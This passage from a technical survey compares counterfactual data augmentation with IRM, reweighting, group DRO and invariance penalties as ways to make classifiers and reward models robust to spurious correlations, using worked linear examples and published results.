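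Román Jaimes measured consistency, the share of pairs for which a model labels both the original and the edited version correctly. Training on 14,631 originals and their edits raised consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal amount of fresh original data in each round of training raised accuracy to 88.4% and left consistency at 81.0%. Román Jaimes attributes the fall in accuracy to forgetting. The mix of labels may also have contributed, because the edits never produce the neutral label, so it made up only a sixth of the combined data instead of a third.

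Adding original data back would restore part of the spurious correlation in the running example. It did no such harm here, perhaps because the two sentences together determine the label, so the phrase adds little once a model has learned to compare them. The test was limited to ELECTRA-Small, a small model from 2020. The edited test pairs also came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the gain in consistency may not carry over to other kinds of edit.

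*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach with larger models. The researchers trained reward models, which learn to score a chatbot's answers from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Such models often reward length or formatting because these are correlated with preference in the training data. A language model listed attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, then rewrote answers to be better or worse on one attribute at a time. The better version was labeled as preferred. The researchers did not have to specify which features were spurious.

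The training data also included tie pairs, in which two answers were attached to an unrelated question and the model was trained to score them equally. With both additions, a reward model based on Gemma-2 9B, an open model from 2024, chose the better answer in 87.8% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method. For a model based on Qwen2.5 7B, the gain over the earlier method was only 1.1 points, and accuracy on the difficult chat questions was 3 points lower. The Gemma model also did better on 21 of 23 tests that paraphrased the text or added irrelevant material.

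Srivastava and colleagues found that the edits alone worked less well than the edits combined with any kind of tie pair they tried. One reason can be seen in a linear reward model, which learns from the difference between two answers' scores, θ·δ. An ideal edit changes only a core attribute, so the spurious features cancel out of δ. The edited pair therefore raises the core weight but gives no direct signal about the spurious weights. A tie pair whose answers differ in length or style does give such a signal. Srivastava and colleagues add that real edits often change a spurious attribute along with the core one, as when a clearer answer is also longer.

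They also prove a result about how many edits are needed when there are many spurious attributes. In their model, all attributes are either present or absent, the true reward depends only on the core ones, and each edit reverses one core attribute and leaves the other attributes unchanged. With a regression that favours few nonzero weights, the part of the error bound that shrinks as edits accumulate is proportional to

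√(log(k + ℓ)/m),

where k is the number of core attributes, ℓ the number of spurious ones and m the number of edited examples. Going from 100 attributes in total to 10,000 therefore only doubles the number of edits needed to keep this part the same. The proof assumes that the edits cover the core attributes, so it doesn't help with an attribute that the language model left off its list.

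## Errors in edited and generated counterfactuals

A counterfactual example can go wrong in four ways. The edit may accidentally change a core feature or remove only part of the spurious one. The example may also have the wrong label or contain a trace of the generator that ordinary examples don't have. Human editors have made some of these mistakes, as with the negation words in the inference data, and language and image models can now repeat them in thousands of examples.

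### What each error does to the weights

In the running example, an exact label-preserving edit reverses the mean of the spurious feature. The table shows the least-squares weights after adding one edited copy of every training example. Each row uses copies with a different error.

| Edited copies | Core weight | Spurious weight | Error, training domain | Error, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
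| Exact | 0.50 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Spurious feature moves only halfway | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.7% | 50% |
| Core feature also moves half a unit towards the other class | 0.48 | −0.05 | 21.3% | 11.6% |
| One copy in five has the wrong label | 0.40 | 0.08 | 8.5% | 27.8% |
| Generator adds a mark that reveals the label | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.3% | 91% |

When the spurious feature moves only halfway in the counterfactual copies, the feature is pure noise there, so the copies dilute the training correlation instead of cancelling it. The constraint θ·δ = 0 avoids this problem because it depends only on the direction of δ.

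An accidental change to the core feature has the opposite effect. The spurious feature gets a small negative weight as a suppressor, as it did when label-flipping edits were too small. The negative weight reduces error in this test domain but increases it in the training domain, so the worst-case error rises from 15.9% to 21.3%. The constraint does not prevent this, because a tilted pair difference gives a tilted weight vector. The noise bound of Bai and colleagues covers such errors.

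In a copy with the wrong label, the spurious feature agrees with the recorded label again, which restores part of the training correlation. The constraint does not use the copies' labels, so it still works if the edit is correct.

The error in the last row is the most damaging. It occurs, for example, when an image generator adds a faint texture whose sign matches the label in every copy, while real images have no such texture. The predictor can fit the copies using the texture, so they no longer reduce its reliance on the spurious feature, and the core and spurious weights return to the 1 to 2 ratio they had without copies. The constraint also fails, because the pair difference is now (0, 4, −1), which only requires the texture's weight to be four times the spurious weight. Since the original images have no texture, the texture's weight can take any value without affecting the training loss,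 and the spurious weight stays at 1/3.

A mark that is the same in every copy does not harm a linear predictor here, because it is uncorrelated with the label and both features. A neural network could still use it to distinguish copies from originals and treat the background differently in each.

### Guessing the context behind a text

An edit can be right for the most likely reading of a text and still be incomplete. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) analyses editors that infer the most probable context of an input and then edit it as if that context were certain. The paper calls such an editor a context-guessing machine, whether it is a person, a program or a trained model.

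In one text example, the task is to predict whether a product review is helpful, and the prediction should not depend on whether the reviewer likes the product. Half the reviewers like it. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and write in a positive tone if they like the product and a negative tone if they don't. The rest are sarcastic and write in a positive tone if they dislike the product and a neutral tone if they like it. As a result, 90% of reviews with a positive tone come from reviewers who like the product.

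To make a counterfactual of a review with a positive tone, an editor rewrites it as if the reviewer had felt the opposite way. A sincere reviewer would have written in a negative tone, and a sarcastic one in a neutral tone. Proper augmentation adds both versions with the same helpfulness label. An editor who guesses the context assumes the reviewer was satisfied and adds only the negative version. The classifier then learns to treat positive and negative tones alike, but it can still treat a neutral tone differently.

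This example has a gap only if the training data contain no neutral reviews or the editor misreads them. Only a sarcastic reviewer who liked the product can write a neutral review, so a well-informed editor would change it into a positive one. That pair would link the neutral tone to the other two tones.

Mouli and colleagues also prove, independently of the text example, that guessing never imposes more invariance than the full set of contexts, and sometimes imposes less. It never imposes more because every counterfactual that follows from the guess is also possible under the full set. To show that it can impose less, they let X = Z + 2U, where Z is the spurious variable, equal to −1 or 1, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If X = 1, then Z is −1 with probability 2/3. An editor who assumes that Z is −1 and changes it to 1 gets X = 3. Guessing therefore pairs 1 with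 3 and −1 with −3, while the full set of contexts also pairs 1 with −1. A classifier trained on the guesses may still respond differently to positive and negative values of X.

A linear score θx is the same at x = 1 and x = 3 only if θ is zero. Guessing at counterfactuals harms a linear predictor only when the missing ones would have moved the input in a direction that the others don't cover. For example, if tone is a single number between −1 and 1, a pair of positive and negative reviews is enough to remove its weight. If neutral phrases have their own feature, the pair doesn't constrain the weight on that feature.

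As a remedy, Mouli and colleagues suggest drawing the context at random from its distribution given the text, or showing annotators all the likely contexts. They report no experiments on either method.

### Clinical notes by another caregiver

Hospitals often send patients with a certain condition to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can predict the diagnosis. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal model of this case. The diagnosis Y determines the clinical content of the note, and the note X depends on that content and on the caregiver C. Only the distribution of caregivers among diagnoses differs between domains, and it can change arbitrarily. The running example has the same structure, with C equal to y in training and −y at test.

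If the clinical content can be recovered exactly from the note, the best classifier for data in which caregivers are independent of diagnoses uses only that content. Makar and colleagues showed in 2022 that this classifier has the same error rate in every domain and the lowest possible worst-case error. Feder and colleagues try to create data with this independence by producing, for each patient, the note that each caregiver would have written.

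The difficulty is to change the style and nothing else. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model that imitates this caregiver may add high blood pressure to the note of a patient who doesn't have it. To avoid this, Feder and colleagues use records of medications, laboratory results and vital signs to find similar patients, and then apply one of two methods:

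1. A language model rewrites the note in the style of notes that the other caregiver wrote about similar patients.
2. The change between two notes about a similar patient provides the edit. If x_A,pre represents an earlier note about patient A as a vector, and the other caregiver wrote the final note about the similar patient B, the counterfactual final note for A is x_A,pre + (x_B − x_B,pre).

Economists call the second method difference-in-differences. It assumes that A's notes would have changed the same way B's did. If B recovered during the stay and A didn't, the difference includes B's recovery as well as the style, so the edit changes a core feature.

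A pair of invented notes in the paper's appendix shows that changing a note's style can also remove content. GPT-4 wrote a discharge summary for a man with pneumonia and a history of hypertension, then rewrote it as a terser doctor might. The rewrite mentions the pneumonia but omits the hypertension. With the original note's labels, it would be a good example for training a classifier that detects pneumonia, but it would be mislabelled for one that detects hypertension.

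### A bound that depends on the quality of the edits

Let R⊥(h) be the error rate of a classifier h when caregivers are independent of diagnoses, and let R_aug(h) be its error rate on the augmented notes of N patients. For any h chosen before seeing the data, Feder and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R⊥(h) ≤ R_aug(h) + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ.

D measures how far the generated notes are from the notes each caregiver would have written. It is the total variation distance between the two distributions, averaged over caregivers. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions, so it lies between 0 and 1.

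D compares the notes without their labels, so a generator that wrote perfectly realistic notes but attached them to the wrong patients would have D = 0. The last term, λ, accounts for such mistakes. In the proof, λ is the sum of the best classifier's error rates on the augmented data and under independence. The theorem in the paper's main text instead defines λ as a difference between two errors and states that it is zero when the edits are exact. The proof doesn't establish that version, and the sum is zero only if the best classifier makes no mistakes. However, another step of the proof shows that R_aug(h) equals R⊥(h) with exact edits and unlimited data, so the extra term is unnecessary in that case.

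The bound can be very loose. When edits in the running example move the spurious feature only halfway, the trained predictor errs on 11% of the augmented data. D is 0.34 and λ is 0.32, so the bound with unlimited data is 77%, while the actual error under independence is 27%.

### How many examples reweighting needs

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by P(Y)P(C)/P(Y, C), so that rare combinations of diagnosis and caregiver count for more. With unlimited data, it gives the same classifier as exact edits if every combination occurs. With N examples, the main term in its error bound is √(2d log(1/δ)/N), where d is the average squared weight. Reweighting therefore needs about d times as many examples as unweighted training to make this term equally small.

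With two equally common diagnoses and two caregivers, d is about 5 if the caregiver matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases, and about 25 if the caregiver matches in 99%. In the running example the match is perfect, so two of the four combinations never occur and no weights can correct the imbalance. The formula for d printed by Feder and colleagues swaps the two distributions, and would never give a value above 2 in the two-caregiver case. Correcting the formula strengthens their argument, but a larger upper bound on the error of reweighting doesn't prove that the error will be larger on a given dataset.

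Feder and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated data with eight values of the spurious attribute. They deliberately made the edits incomplete, moving each example only part of the way to its new attribute value. With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, edits that went 20% of the way on average still gave higher accuracy than reweighting. As the training set grew, accuracy with the incomplete edits levelled off, and reweighting eventually overtook the 20% edits. Edits that went 30% of the way gave the highest accuracy of the methods compared, 84.9%, while a classifier trained on the core features alone reached 93.4%.

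### Results on notes and reviews

Feder and colleagues trained PubMED BERT, a language model for medical text, on intensive-care notes from one Boston hospital and tested it on notes from elsewhere. In recognising clinical conditions, edits by difference-in-differences raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, on average over five runs. The edits also outperformed reweighting and several methods that penalise differences between domains.

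In a second task, the model had to find passages that reveal a patient's demographic traits. Counterfactual augmentation raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 66.9 to 71.9 on notes from outside the original hospital, while reweighting raised it to 70.0. The score barely changed on notes from the original hospital. Adding notes that a language model wrote without matching patients gave 66.5, slightly worse than no augmentation.

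One test of logistic regression used word counts from restaurant reviews, selected so that mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. Accuracy was 64% after this correlation changed. Reweighting raised it to 68%, and GPT-4 rewrites that added or removed the mention of food raised it to 75%. There were 2,537 rewrites but only 926 to 1,000 examples from the other augmentation methods, which may explain part of the rewrites' lead over those methods.

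Feder and colleagues say only that they looked through the generated text and found its quality satisfactory. They varied the accuracy of the counterfactuals in the simulation but reported no error rate or measure of diversity for the generated notes or reviews.

### Retrieving words before editing

Language models asked to flip a text's label tend to make the same few edits, such as inserting "not". Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, tried to get more varied edits by searching real text first. Given a film review, their retriever, trained on human edits, searched about 8 million sentences for ones with a related meaning and the opposite sentiment. GPT-3 then edited the review using words from the retrieved sentences.

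Adding GPT-3 edits made with retrieval for 1,700 reviews, about 7% of the training set, raised the accuracy of the language model DeBERTa on short film-review excerpts (the SST-2 dataset) from 84.6% to 90.8%. Accuracy was 88.2% with human edits and 88.4% with GPT-3 edits made without retrieval. On Yelp reviews, GPT-3 edits made without retrieval did as well as those made with it. Retrieval helped most clearly on HANS, a test of whether inference models rely on word overlap, where accuracy was 68.2% without edits, 64.4% with GPT-3 edits alone and 72.6% with GPT-3 edits and retrieval.

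Dixit and colleagues measured both the accuracy and the diversity of edited examples. In samples they checked by hand, 41% of the edited film reviews and 40% of the edited inference examples had the wrong label. The edited reviews shared fewer word sequences with their originals than human edits did, but this measures distance from the original rather than variety among the edits. A count of edit types is closer to measuring diversity in the sense of how many core features change. On inference data, GPT-3 alone used negation 1,400 times, and the full method used it 691 times.

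Training can benefit from edits even when many of their labels are wrong. In the running example, suppose that every example has a label-flipping edit, but 40% of the edits change only the recorded label. The weights become 0.32 on the core feature and −0.05 on the spurious one, with errors of 25% in the training domain and 10% in the test domain. The training-domain error is higher than the 15.9% from exact edits, but the test error is far below the 91% without edits. Both successful and failed edits pair the old spurious feature with the new label, so both help to cancel the correlation. In the film-review experiment, wrong edits made up less than 3% of the training data.

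Dixit and colleagues attribute their gains to diversity. They didn't vary diversity while holding the error rate fixed, so their experiments don't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of errors.

### Letting classifiers vote on what to edit

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *COBA*, break a text into short subject-predicate-object statements before editing it. Several classifiers then vote on which words determine the label. If most of them rely on a word, the method treats it as a core feature, and a language model changes the statements that contain it so that the label flips. The method treats words that only a minority of classifiers rely on as spurious and leaves them in the text. It also shuffles or deletes some of the remaining statements, and the language model turns the result back into prose.

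BERT's accuracy rose from 91.5% to 95.4% on ordinary film reviews and from 52.3% to 87.2% on the human-edited reviews of Kaushik and colleagues. But an earlier automatic method, AutoCAD, reached 86.1% on the human-edited reviews. On human-edited inference pairs, the two methods scored 75.8% and 75.6%.

The vote is a weak test of what is spurious, because all the classifiers learn from the same biased data. In the running example, every well-fitted classifier gives the spurious feature twice the weight of the core one. If this led an editor to reverse the spurious feature along with the label and leave the core feature alone, least squares would give the core feature a weight of 0 and the spurious one 0.4, and 97.7% of test predictions would be wrong. Users can protect words they already know to be spurious, but then the method depends on what they know.

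Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't extensively evaluate the accuracy of the edits to the statements. They compared 100 augmented reviews with their originals by measuring the similarity of their BERT vector representations. The average similarity was 0.953, against 0.964 for AutoCAD. This difference is small and doesn't show how much the edits varied from one another.

### Chest X-rays with an induced correlation

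In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (September 2026), Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas tested generated medical images. They selected chest X-rays so that sex predicted pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. At the second-highest level of bias, 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had the condition. They generated images with the opposite imbalance, added them to the training set, and tested a classifier on unbiased data.

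The generators differ in what else they change along with the requested variable. A "deterministic" generator holds every other variable fixed. An "undirected" one also changes whatever is statistically associated with the requested variable. A "causal" one follows an assumed causal graph in which age affects effusion and both affect lung volume, so adding an effusion should reduce lung volume without changing the patient's age.

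To measure accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues used separate models to estimate the variables from the generated images. When they requested a change in effusion, 6% to 7% of the images appeared to have the wrong status, and so the wrong label. The patient's apparent age shifted by an average of 9.7 years with the undirected generator, and by 3.5 and 3.8 years with the deterministic and causal ones. Changing lung size mistakenly flipped the effusion status in 56% of images from the undirected generator and in just over 30% from the others. These generators were trained on data without the induced bias, so generators trained on the biased data may make more errors.

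With all images labelled, the classifier's AUC (the chance that it ranks a sick patient above a healthy one) was 91.4% without the induced correlation and 81.8% at the 95% level. Adding counterfactual images raised the AUC at the 95% level to between 82.6% and 84.3%, so the best generator recovered about a quarter of the loss. At the highest level of bias, where no man was sick and no woman was healthy, the AUC was 50.3%, and adding newly generated images raised it by less than 2 points. A generator trained on such data cannot learn which differences between the images come from sex and which from disease.

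The researchers also measured diversity as the spread of the images in a pretrained network's feature space. Images generated from scratch were more varied than edits of existing images, but generally less realistic. When only 1% of the real images had labels, the more varied images gave a higher AUC at all four bias levels tested, with every generator. The edited counterfactuals may have been too alike because there were so few labelled images to edit.

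A causal graph helps only if it is correct. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the arrows in the assumed graph in a test on coloured digits, the causal generator did no better than the worse of the other two generators.

### Errors in reward-model pairs

The reward models of Srivastava and colleagues learn from both kinds of counterfactual, so errors can enter in two places. The logistic loss on a pair of answers is log(1 + e^(−θ·δ)), where θ is the vector of weights and δ is the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other. Suppose each rewrite is meant to change only accuracy, and improves it by one unit, but also makes the answer half a unit longer. Every δ is then (1, 0.5), and gradient descent from zero gives length half as much weight as accuracy.

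Training on tie pairs counteracts this by pulling the length weight towards zero. If the tied answers also differ in quality, it lowers the core weight too. Pairing the answers with an unrelated question reduces that risk because neither answer is then a good one. The benchmark scores for these models measure the finished reward model, so they can't show how often a rewrite changed more than the intended attribute.

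## Counterfactual pairs compared with more domains, reweighting and balanced groups

A label-preserving pair identifies one direction for a linear predictor to ignore. Other methods get similar information from labelled data from several domains, or from a record of the spurious feature for each training example, without needing a second version of any example.

### How many domains invariant risk minimisation needs

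Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features whose best weights are the same in every training domain. It chooses a map Φ from inputs to features, and weights β on those features, to minimise total risk under the constraint that β is optimal in each domain separately.

In the running example, two labelled domains are enough for IRM to drop the spurious feature. Suppose that feature averages 2y in one domain and y in the other, with noise of variance 1 in both. Its best logistic weight is then 4 in the first domain and 2 in the second, while the core feature's best weight is 2 in both, so IRM has to drop the spurious feature and can keep the core one. The resulting predictor has 15.9% error even where the correlation reverses, although neither training domain contained a reversal.

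With two spurious features, IRM can fail if it trains on only two domains. Suppose the features average 2y and y in one domain, and y and 2y in the other. Their sum averages 3y in both domains, so the best weight on the sum is the same in both and IRM keeps it. IRM then finds the same predictor as ordinary training on the pooled data, which is wrong 1% of the time in training and 93% of the time if both features reverse. A third domain where both features average y would fix this, because their sum would average 2y there.

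Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general rule for their Gaussian model, assuming unlimited data from each domain. With d spurious dimensions, the best core-only predictor solves the linear IRM problem if and only if there are more than d training domains. With E ≤ d domains, some linear map meets IRM's condition, keeps d + 1 − E spurious dimensions and has lower risk than the best core-only predictor. A solution can even use no core features and still make fewer training errors than that predictor. In the example with two domains, the sum of the spurious features alone has a training error of only 1.7%.

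When the noise is the same in every domain, IRM's condition reduces to ignoring the differences between the domains' average inputs for a given label. E domains supply at most E − 1 independent differences, so d spurious directions require at least d + 1 domains. For 20 spurious directions, IRM needs 21 labelled datasets, while the counterfactual approach needs 20 exact pairs and labelled data from one domain. The pairs require less labelling, but somebody must be able to make or find them. Beyond the labels, IRM requires only a record of which domain each example came from.

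The theorem also assumes that certain coincidences don't occur. In the running example, the spurious feature could have mean 2y and noise variance 1 in one domain, and mean y and noise variance ½ in the other. Its logistic weight would then be 4 in both domains, so IRM would keep it, even though two domains are enough to meet the theorem's count requirement for one spurious feature.

IRM's guarantees have other limits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that several predictors can be invariant at once, and that the one with the lowest training risk may do worse than another in domains far from the training ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues also study inputs that are a nonlinear function of the features. They construct a predictor that agrees with the core-only one on nearly all the training data but uses the spurious features elsewhere. With 100 spurious dimensions,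 the two can differ on as few as 4 in a million training examples. IRM's usual penalty, which measures how far β is from optimal in each domain, barely changes as a result. In a sufficiently distant domain, the constructed predictor behaves like one from ordinary training.

### Using the domain averages directly

IRM is also hard to optimise, because its objective has many local solutions. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, avoid this by computing the spurious directions before training. Their first method, ISR-Mean, has three steps:

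1. Average the inputs with label +1 in each domain.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ between domains.
3. Project those directions out of every input and train a linear classifier on the result.

The core features have the same average in every domain, so they cancel when one domain's average is subtracted from another's. In the running example, the averages are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their difference is (0, 4), the same vector that a label-preserving pair gives. Noisy counterfactual matching, the method of Bai and colleagues, uses the same projection and differs only in taking the directions from counterfactual pairs instead of domain averages.

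Averages need more data than exact pairs do. The two versions in an exact pair share the same core noise, so it cancels completely, whereas the noise in averages shrinks only gradually as examples are added. It takes about 22 positive examples from each domain to bring the typical error in the core coordinate down to 0.3, the size of the larger error in the noisy pairs used earlier. If the animals look different in the two domains, the difference between averages includes a core direction, however many examples there are.

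Like IRM, ISR-Mean needs more than d domains. The second method, ISR-Cov, needs only two, because it compares covariance matrices. If the noise in the spurious features has a different variance in the two domains, the difference between the matrices reveals all the spurious directions. ISR-Cov doesn't work in the running example, where that variance doesn't change. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) also requires fewer domains, with the number growing more slowly than the number of spurious dimensions, but its proof requires what the paper calls "fairly special assumptions" about linear data.

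Wang and colleagues tested these counts on artificial data with five core and five spurious features and 10,000 examples per domain. ISR-Mean matched the best core-only predictor with more than five domains, and ISR-Cov matched it with two or more when the variances differed. IRM and the other methods needed more domains.

### Reweighting by a known nuisance

If the training data record the spurious feature, one can work within a single domain. Puli and colleagues call this feature a nuisance. In a 2021 paper on nuisance-randomised distillation, they used the example weights from the previous section to make the nuisance independent of the label. For chest X-rays, they used the parts of the image outside the lungs as the nuisance.

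Independence in the weighted data doesn't always produce a robust predictor. For example, suppose the background b in the earlier inputs x₁ = y + b + noise and x₂ = b + noise is either 2 or −2, and weighting makes b independent of y. Least squares then gives a score proportional to x₁ − 0.8x₂, because x₂ is a noisy measure of b and subtracting all of it would add too much noise. A fifth of the background remains in this score, so its error rate is 32% in a new domain where b = −2y. The score x₁ − x₂, which the pair constraint would select, has an error rate of 24% for any value of b.

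Puli and colleagues therefore also require that, in the weighted data, the label and the nuisance stay independent once the model's representation of the input is known. Here x₁ − x₂ meets this condition and x₁ − 0.8x₂ doesn't. They prove that, among the representations that meet the condition, the most informative one performs best however the relation between nuisance and label changes.

This method needs every combination of label and nuisance to occur in training, and it needs many examples if some combinations are rare. The reweighting that Feder and colleagues compared with edits has the same requirements.

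### Group-robust training and balanced last layers

Group DRO minimises the risk of the worst group. If a new domain only mixes the same groups in different proportions, its risk is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest one. With enough data, minimising the largest risk therefore gives the best guarantee over all such mixtures.

Weighting the groups equally is a weaker objective because it minimizes only the average of the group risks. Suppose the running example has two groups, in which the spurious feature averages 2y and −y. Least squares with equal group weights gives the core feature a weight of 0.48 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.07. The spurious weight is positive because the positive correlation is stronger than the negative one, and the second group has an error rate of 20.1%. Group DRO with squared error sets the spurious weight to zero, which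 gives both groups an error rate of 15.9%.

But group DRO protects only against mixtures of the training groups. In the earlier case where the spurious feature averages 2y in one group and y in the other, group DRO puts equal weight on both features and is wrong 76% of the time when the average becomes −2y. IRM, given the same two groups as domains, drops the spurious feature.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on full neural networks in 2022. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, for hair colour in CelebA, and for MultiNLI (MNLI), where the spurious attribute is whether a negation word is present. In the last two columns, an ISR classifier replaces the last layer of the ordinarily trained network.

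| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO | Ordinary, then ISR-Mean | Ordinary, then ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 87.7% | 90.8% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 84.4% | 88.2% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 64.7% | 78.4% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

Group DRO had the highest accuracy on all three datasets. All the networks also relied on group labels for the validation data, because the researchers stopped training when worst-group accuracy on that data was highest. ISR needs fewer labels for the training examples. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% when only 10% of the examples had a recorded background.

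The gains from replacing the last layer suggest that the networks had learned useful core features but weighted them badly. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) goes further and claims that replacing this layer is enough for robustness. The method freezes the trained network and fits a new linear layer on data in which every group is equally common. This is logistic regression on fixed features, so the linear theory applies. Retraining can't help if the frozen features don't contain the core information.

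Balancing discards a lot of data. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set, water birds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 images, so cutting all four groups to that size leaves 224. Chance variation in a small balanced sample also leaves some weight on the spurious feature. In the running example, with 100 examples split evenly between m = 2 and m = −2, the least-squares weight typically differs from zero by about 0.03, which raises the error in one of the two domains from 15.9% to about 19%. An exact counterfactual pair sets this weight to zero regardless of sample size.

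Wang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on frozen features from CLIP. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 53.0% with ordinary training and 82.5% with reweighting. ISR-Mean raised these to 71.8% and 85.1%. Reweighting alone, which needs no counterfactual pairs, therefore gave most of the improvement from 53.0% to 85.1%.

### Matching penalties and the direction of cause

Veitch and colleagues also work with a single domain and a recorded attribute Z that shouldn't affect the prediction. They add a penalty that makes the distribution of the model's output similar for different values of Z. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The right form of the penalty depends on what causes what:

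- If the label causes the features, the output should be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
- If the features cause the label and a common cause links Z to the label, the output should be independent of Z over all examples together.
- If the features cause the label and selection creates the link, the condition is again the one within each label, provided that the association is purely spurious. This means that once Z is known, the part of the input that Z doesn't affect contains everything useful for predicting the label.

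The running example belongs to the first case. Suppose the spurious feature equals 2z plus noise, and z matches the label in 90% of the training data. Among examples with the same label, changing z from −1 to 1 raises the average score by 4θ₂, where θ₂ is the weight on the spurious feature. The conditional penalty is therefore zero only when θ₂ is zero.

The marginal penalty, which compares all examples with z = 1 to all those with z = −1, harms the predictor here. Examples with z = 1 mostly have label +1, so a good core-only predictor gives them higher scores on average. To make the averages equal, the predictor needs a spurious weight of −0.4 times the core weight. Its error rate is then 43% when z matches the label and 5% when it doesn't. Matching the full score distributions would require both weights to be zero.

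When the features cause the label, the conditional penalty can be the harmful one. Suppose a review's content and its product type both affect how many helpful votes it gets. Among reviews with many votes, those with poor content are more likely to come from a category whose readers vote generously. If reviews in that category are also more cheerful, content and tone become correlated among the reviews with many votes, even if they are unrelated overall. A predictor that uses only the content therefore violates the conditional requirement.

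Among predictors that ignore every change in Z, the one with the lowest training risk is guaranteed to also have the lowest risk in any new domain that has the same causal structure and label frequencies and differs only in confounding or selection. If the label causes the features, this holds without further conditions. If the features cause the label and there is also a common cause, the association must be purely spurious, and the features and the common cause must have additive effects on the label.

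The theorem doesn't guarantee that this predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. The invariant predictor ignores every part of the input that Z affects, including any part that helps to predict the label in every domain. Veitch and colleagues prove that this predictor does have the lowest worst-case risk when the association is purely spurious, the part of the input affected by Z adds no further information about the label, and each value of Z occurs with more than one label.

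Matching distributions does not guarantee that scores match within each pair. Suppose changing Z reverses the sign of a feature whose values are symmetric around zero. The feature's distribution stays the same, so neither penalty discourages weight on it, but any weight on it makes the score change for nearly every example. A label-preserving pair would show this change.

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on the language model BERT. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that they carried information about the rating. With the conditional penalty, reversing this alteration changed 1.4% of predicted labels. With the marginal penalty, the lowest share was 2.8%, and accuracy was much lower.

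The next experiments used real variation in sentiment. One task was to predict whether a product was tagged as clothing, where the product type influences the text. The other was to predict whether readers would find a review helpful, where the text influences the label. As the correlation between sentiment and label changed, models trained in the ordinary way lost accuracy on both tasks and fell below chance on the second. The penalty that matched the causal direction gave the most robust model on both tasks. On the first task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, as the negative weight in the linear example would suggest.

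### Tests of pairs on frozen CLIP features

Bai and colleagues compared noisy counterfactual matching with several of these alternatives by training linear classifiers on frozen CLIP features. They used three datasets:

- ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits in two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so digit shape alone allows 75% accuracy. Colour predicts the label better than that in training, but the relation reverses at test. The pairs show the same digit in different colours.
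- PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The classifier is tested on a style that it didn't see in training. There are no true pairs, so the researchers matched each image with its nearest neighbour.
- Their version of Waterbirds has only 240 images in the minority group. They matched these with 240 images from the majority group of the original dataset. Since the pictures are composites, editing can change the background and keep the bird.

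The table shows results with settings chosen on data from the training domains. "True pairs" are the recoloured digits and edited bird images.

| Method | ColoredMNIST, in-domain | ColoredMNIST, test | PACS, test | Waterbirds, in-domain | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.2% | 9.3% | 93.7% | 88.5% | 78.1% |
| IRM | 79.9% | 11.8% | 93.8% | 83.8% | 70.7% |
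| Group DRO | 79.8% | 12.7% | 93.4% | 90.6% | 68.4% |
| LISA | 70.5% | 69.3% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.2% |
| MatchDG, nearest neighbours | 78.9% | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| MatchDG, true pairs | 79.3% | 18.1% | – | 90.6% | 53.6% |
| Noisy matching, random pairs | 79.4% | 17.6% | 65.3% | 80.4% | 26.9% |
| Noisy matching, nearest neighbours | 73.6% | 64.9% | 95.3% | 89.2% | 52.1% |
| Noisy matching, true pairs | 74.0% | 69.3% | – | 86.4% | 81.2% |

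On ColoredMNIST, true counterfactual pairs closed nearly all of the gap between ordinary training and a linear classifier trained directly on the test domain, which reached 73.0% accuracy. On Waterbirds, the pairs raised worst-group accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered in-domain accuracy by 2.1 points.

Bai and colleagues write that their method, noisy matching, "consistently outperforms all baselines", but their table shows two ties. LISA ties with it on ColoredMNIST at 69.3%, and needs no counterfactual pairs because it trains on blends of two examples that share either a label or a domain, but not both. MatchDG, which uses nearest neighbours, ties with it on PACS at 95.3%. Noisy matching has a clear lead over every alternative in the table only on Waterbirds.

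That comparison omits an important competitor, a reweighted or group-balanced linear classifier. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, reweighting alone added almost 30 points to worst-group accuracy on frozen CLIP features. They used a different version of Waterbirds and started from a different accuracy, so we can't tell from the two sets of scores which method is better. Group DRO led in the earlier table but, surprisingly, did worse than ordinary training in Bai and colleagues' experiment. Choosing its settings by in-domain accuracy may partly explain this.

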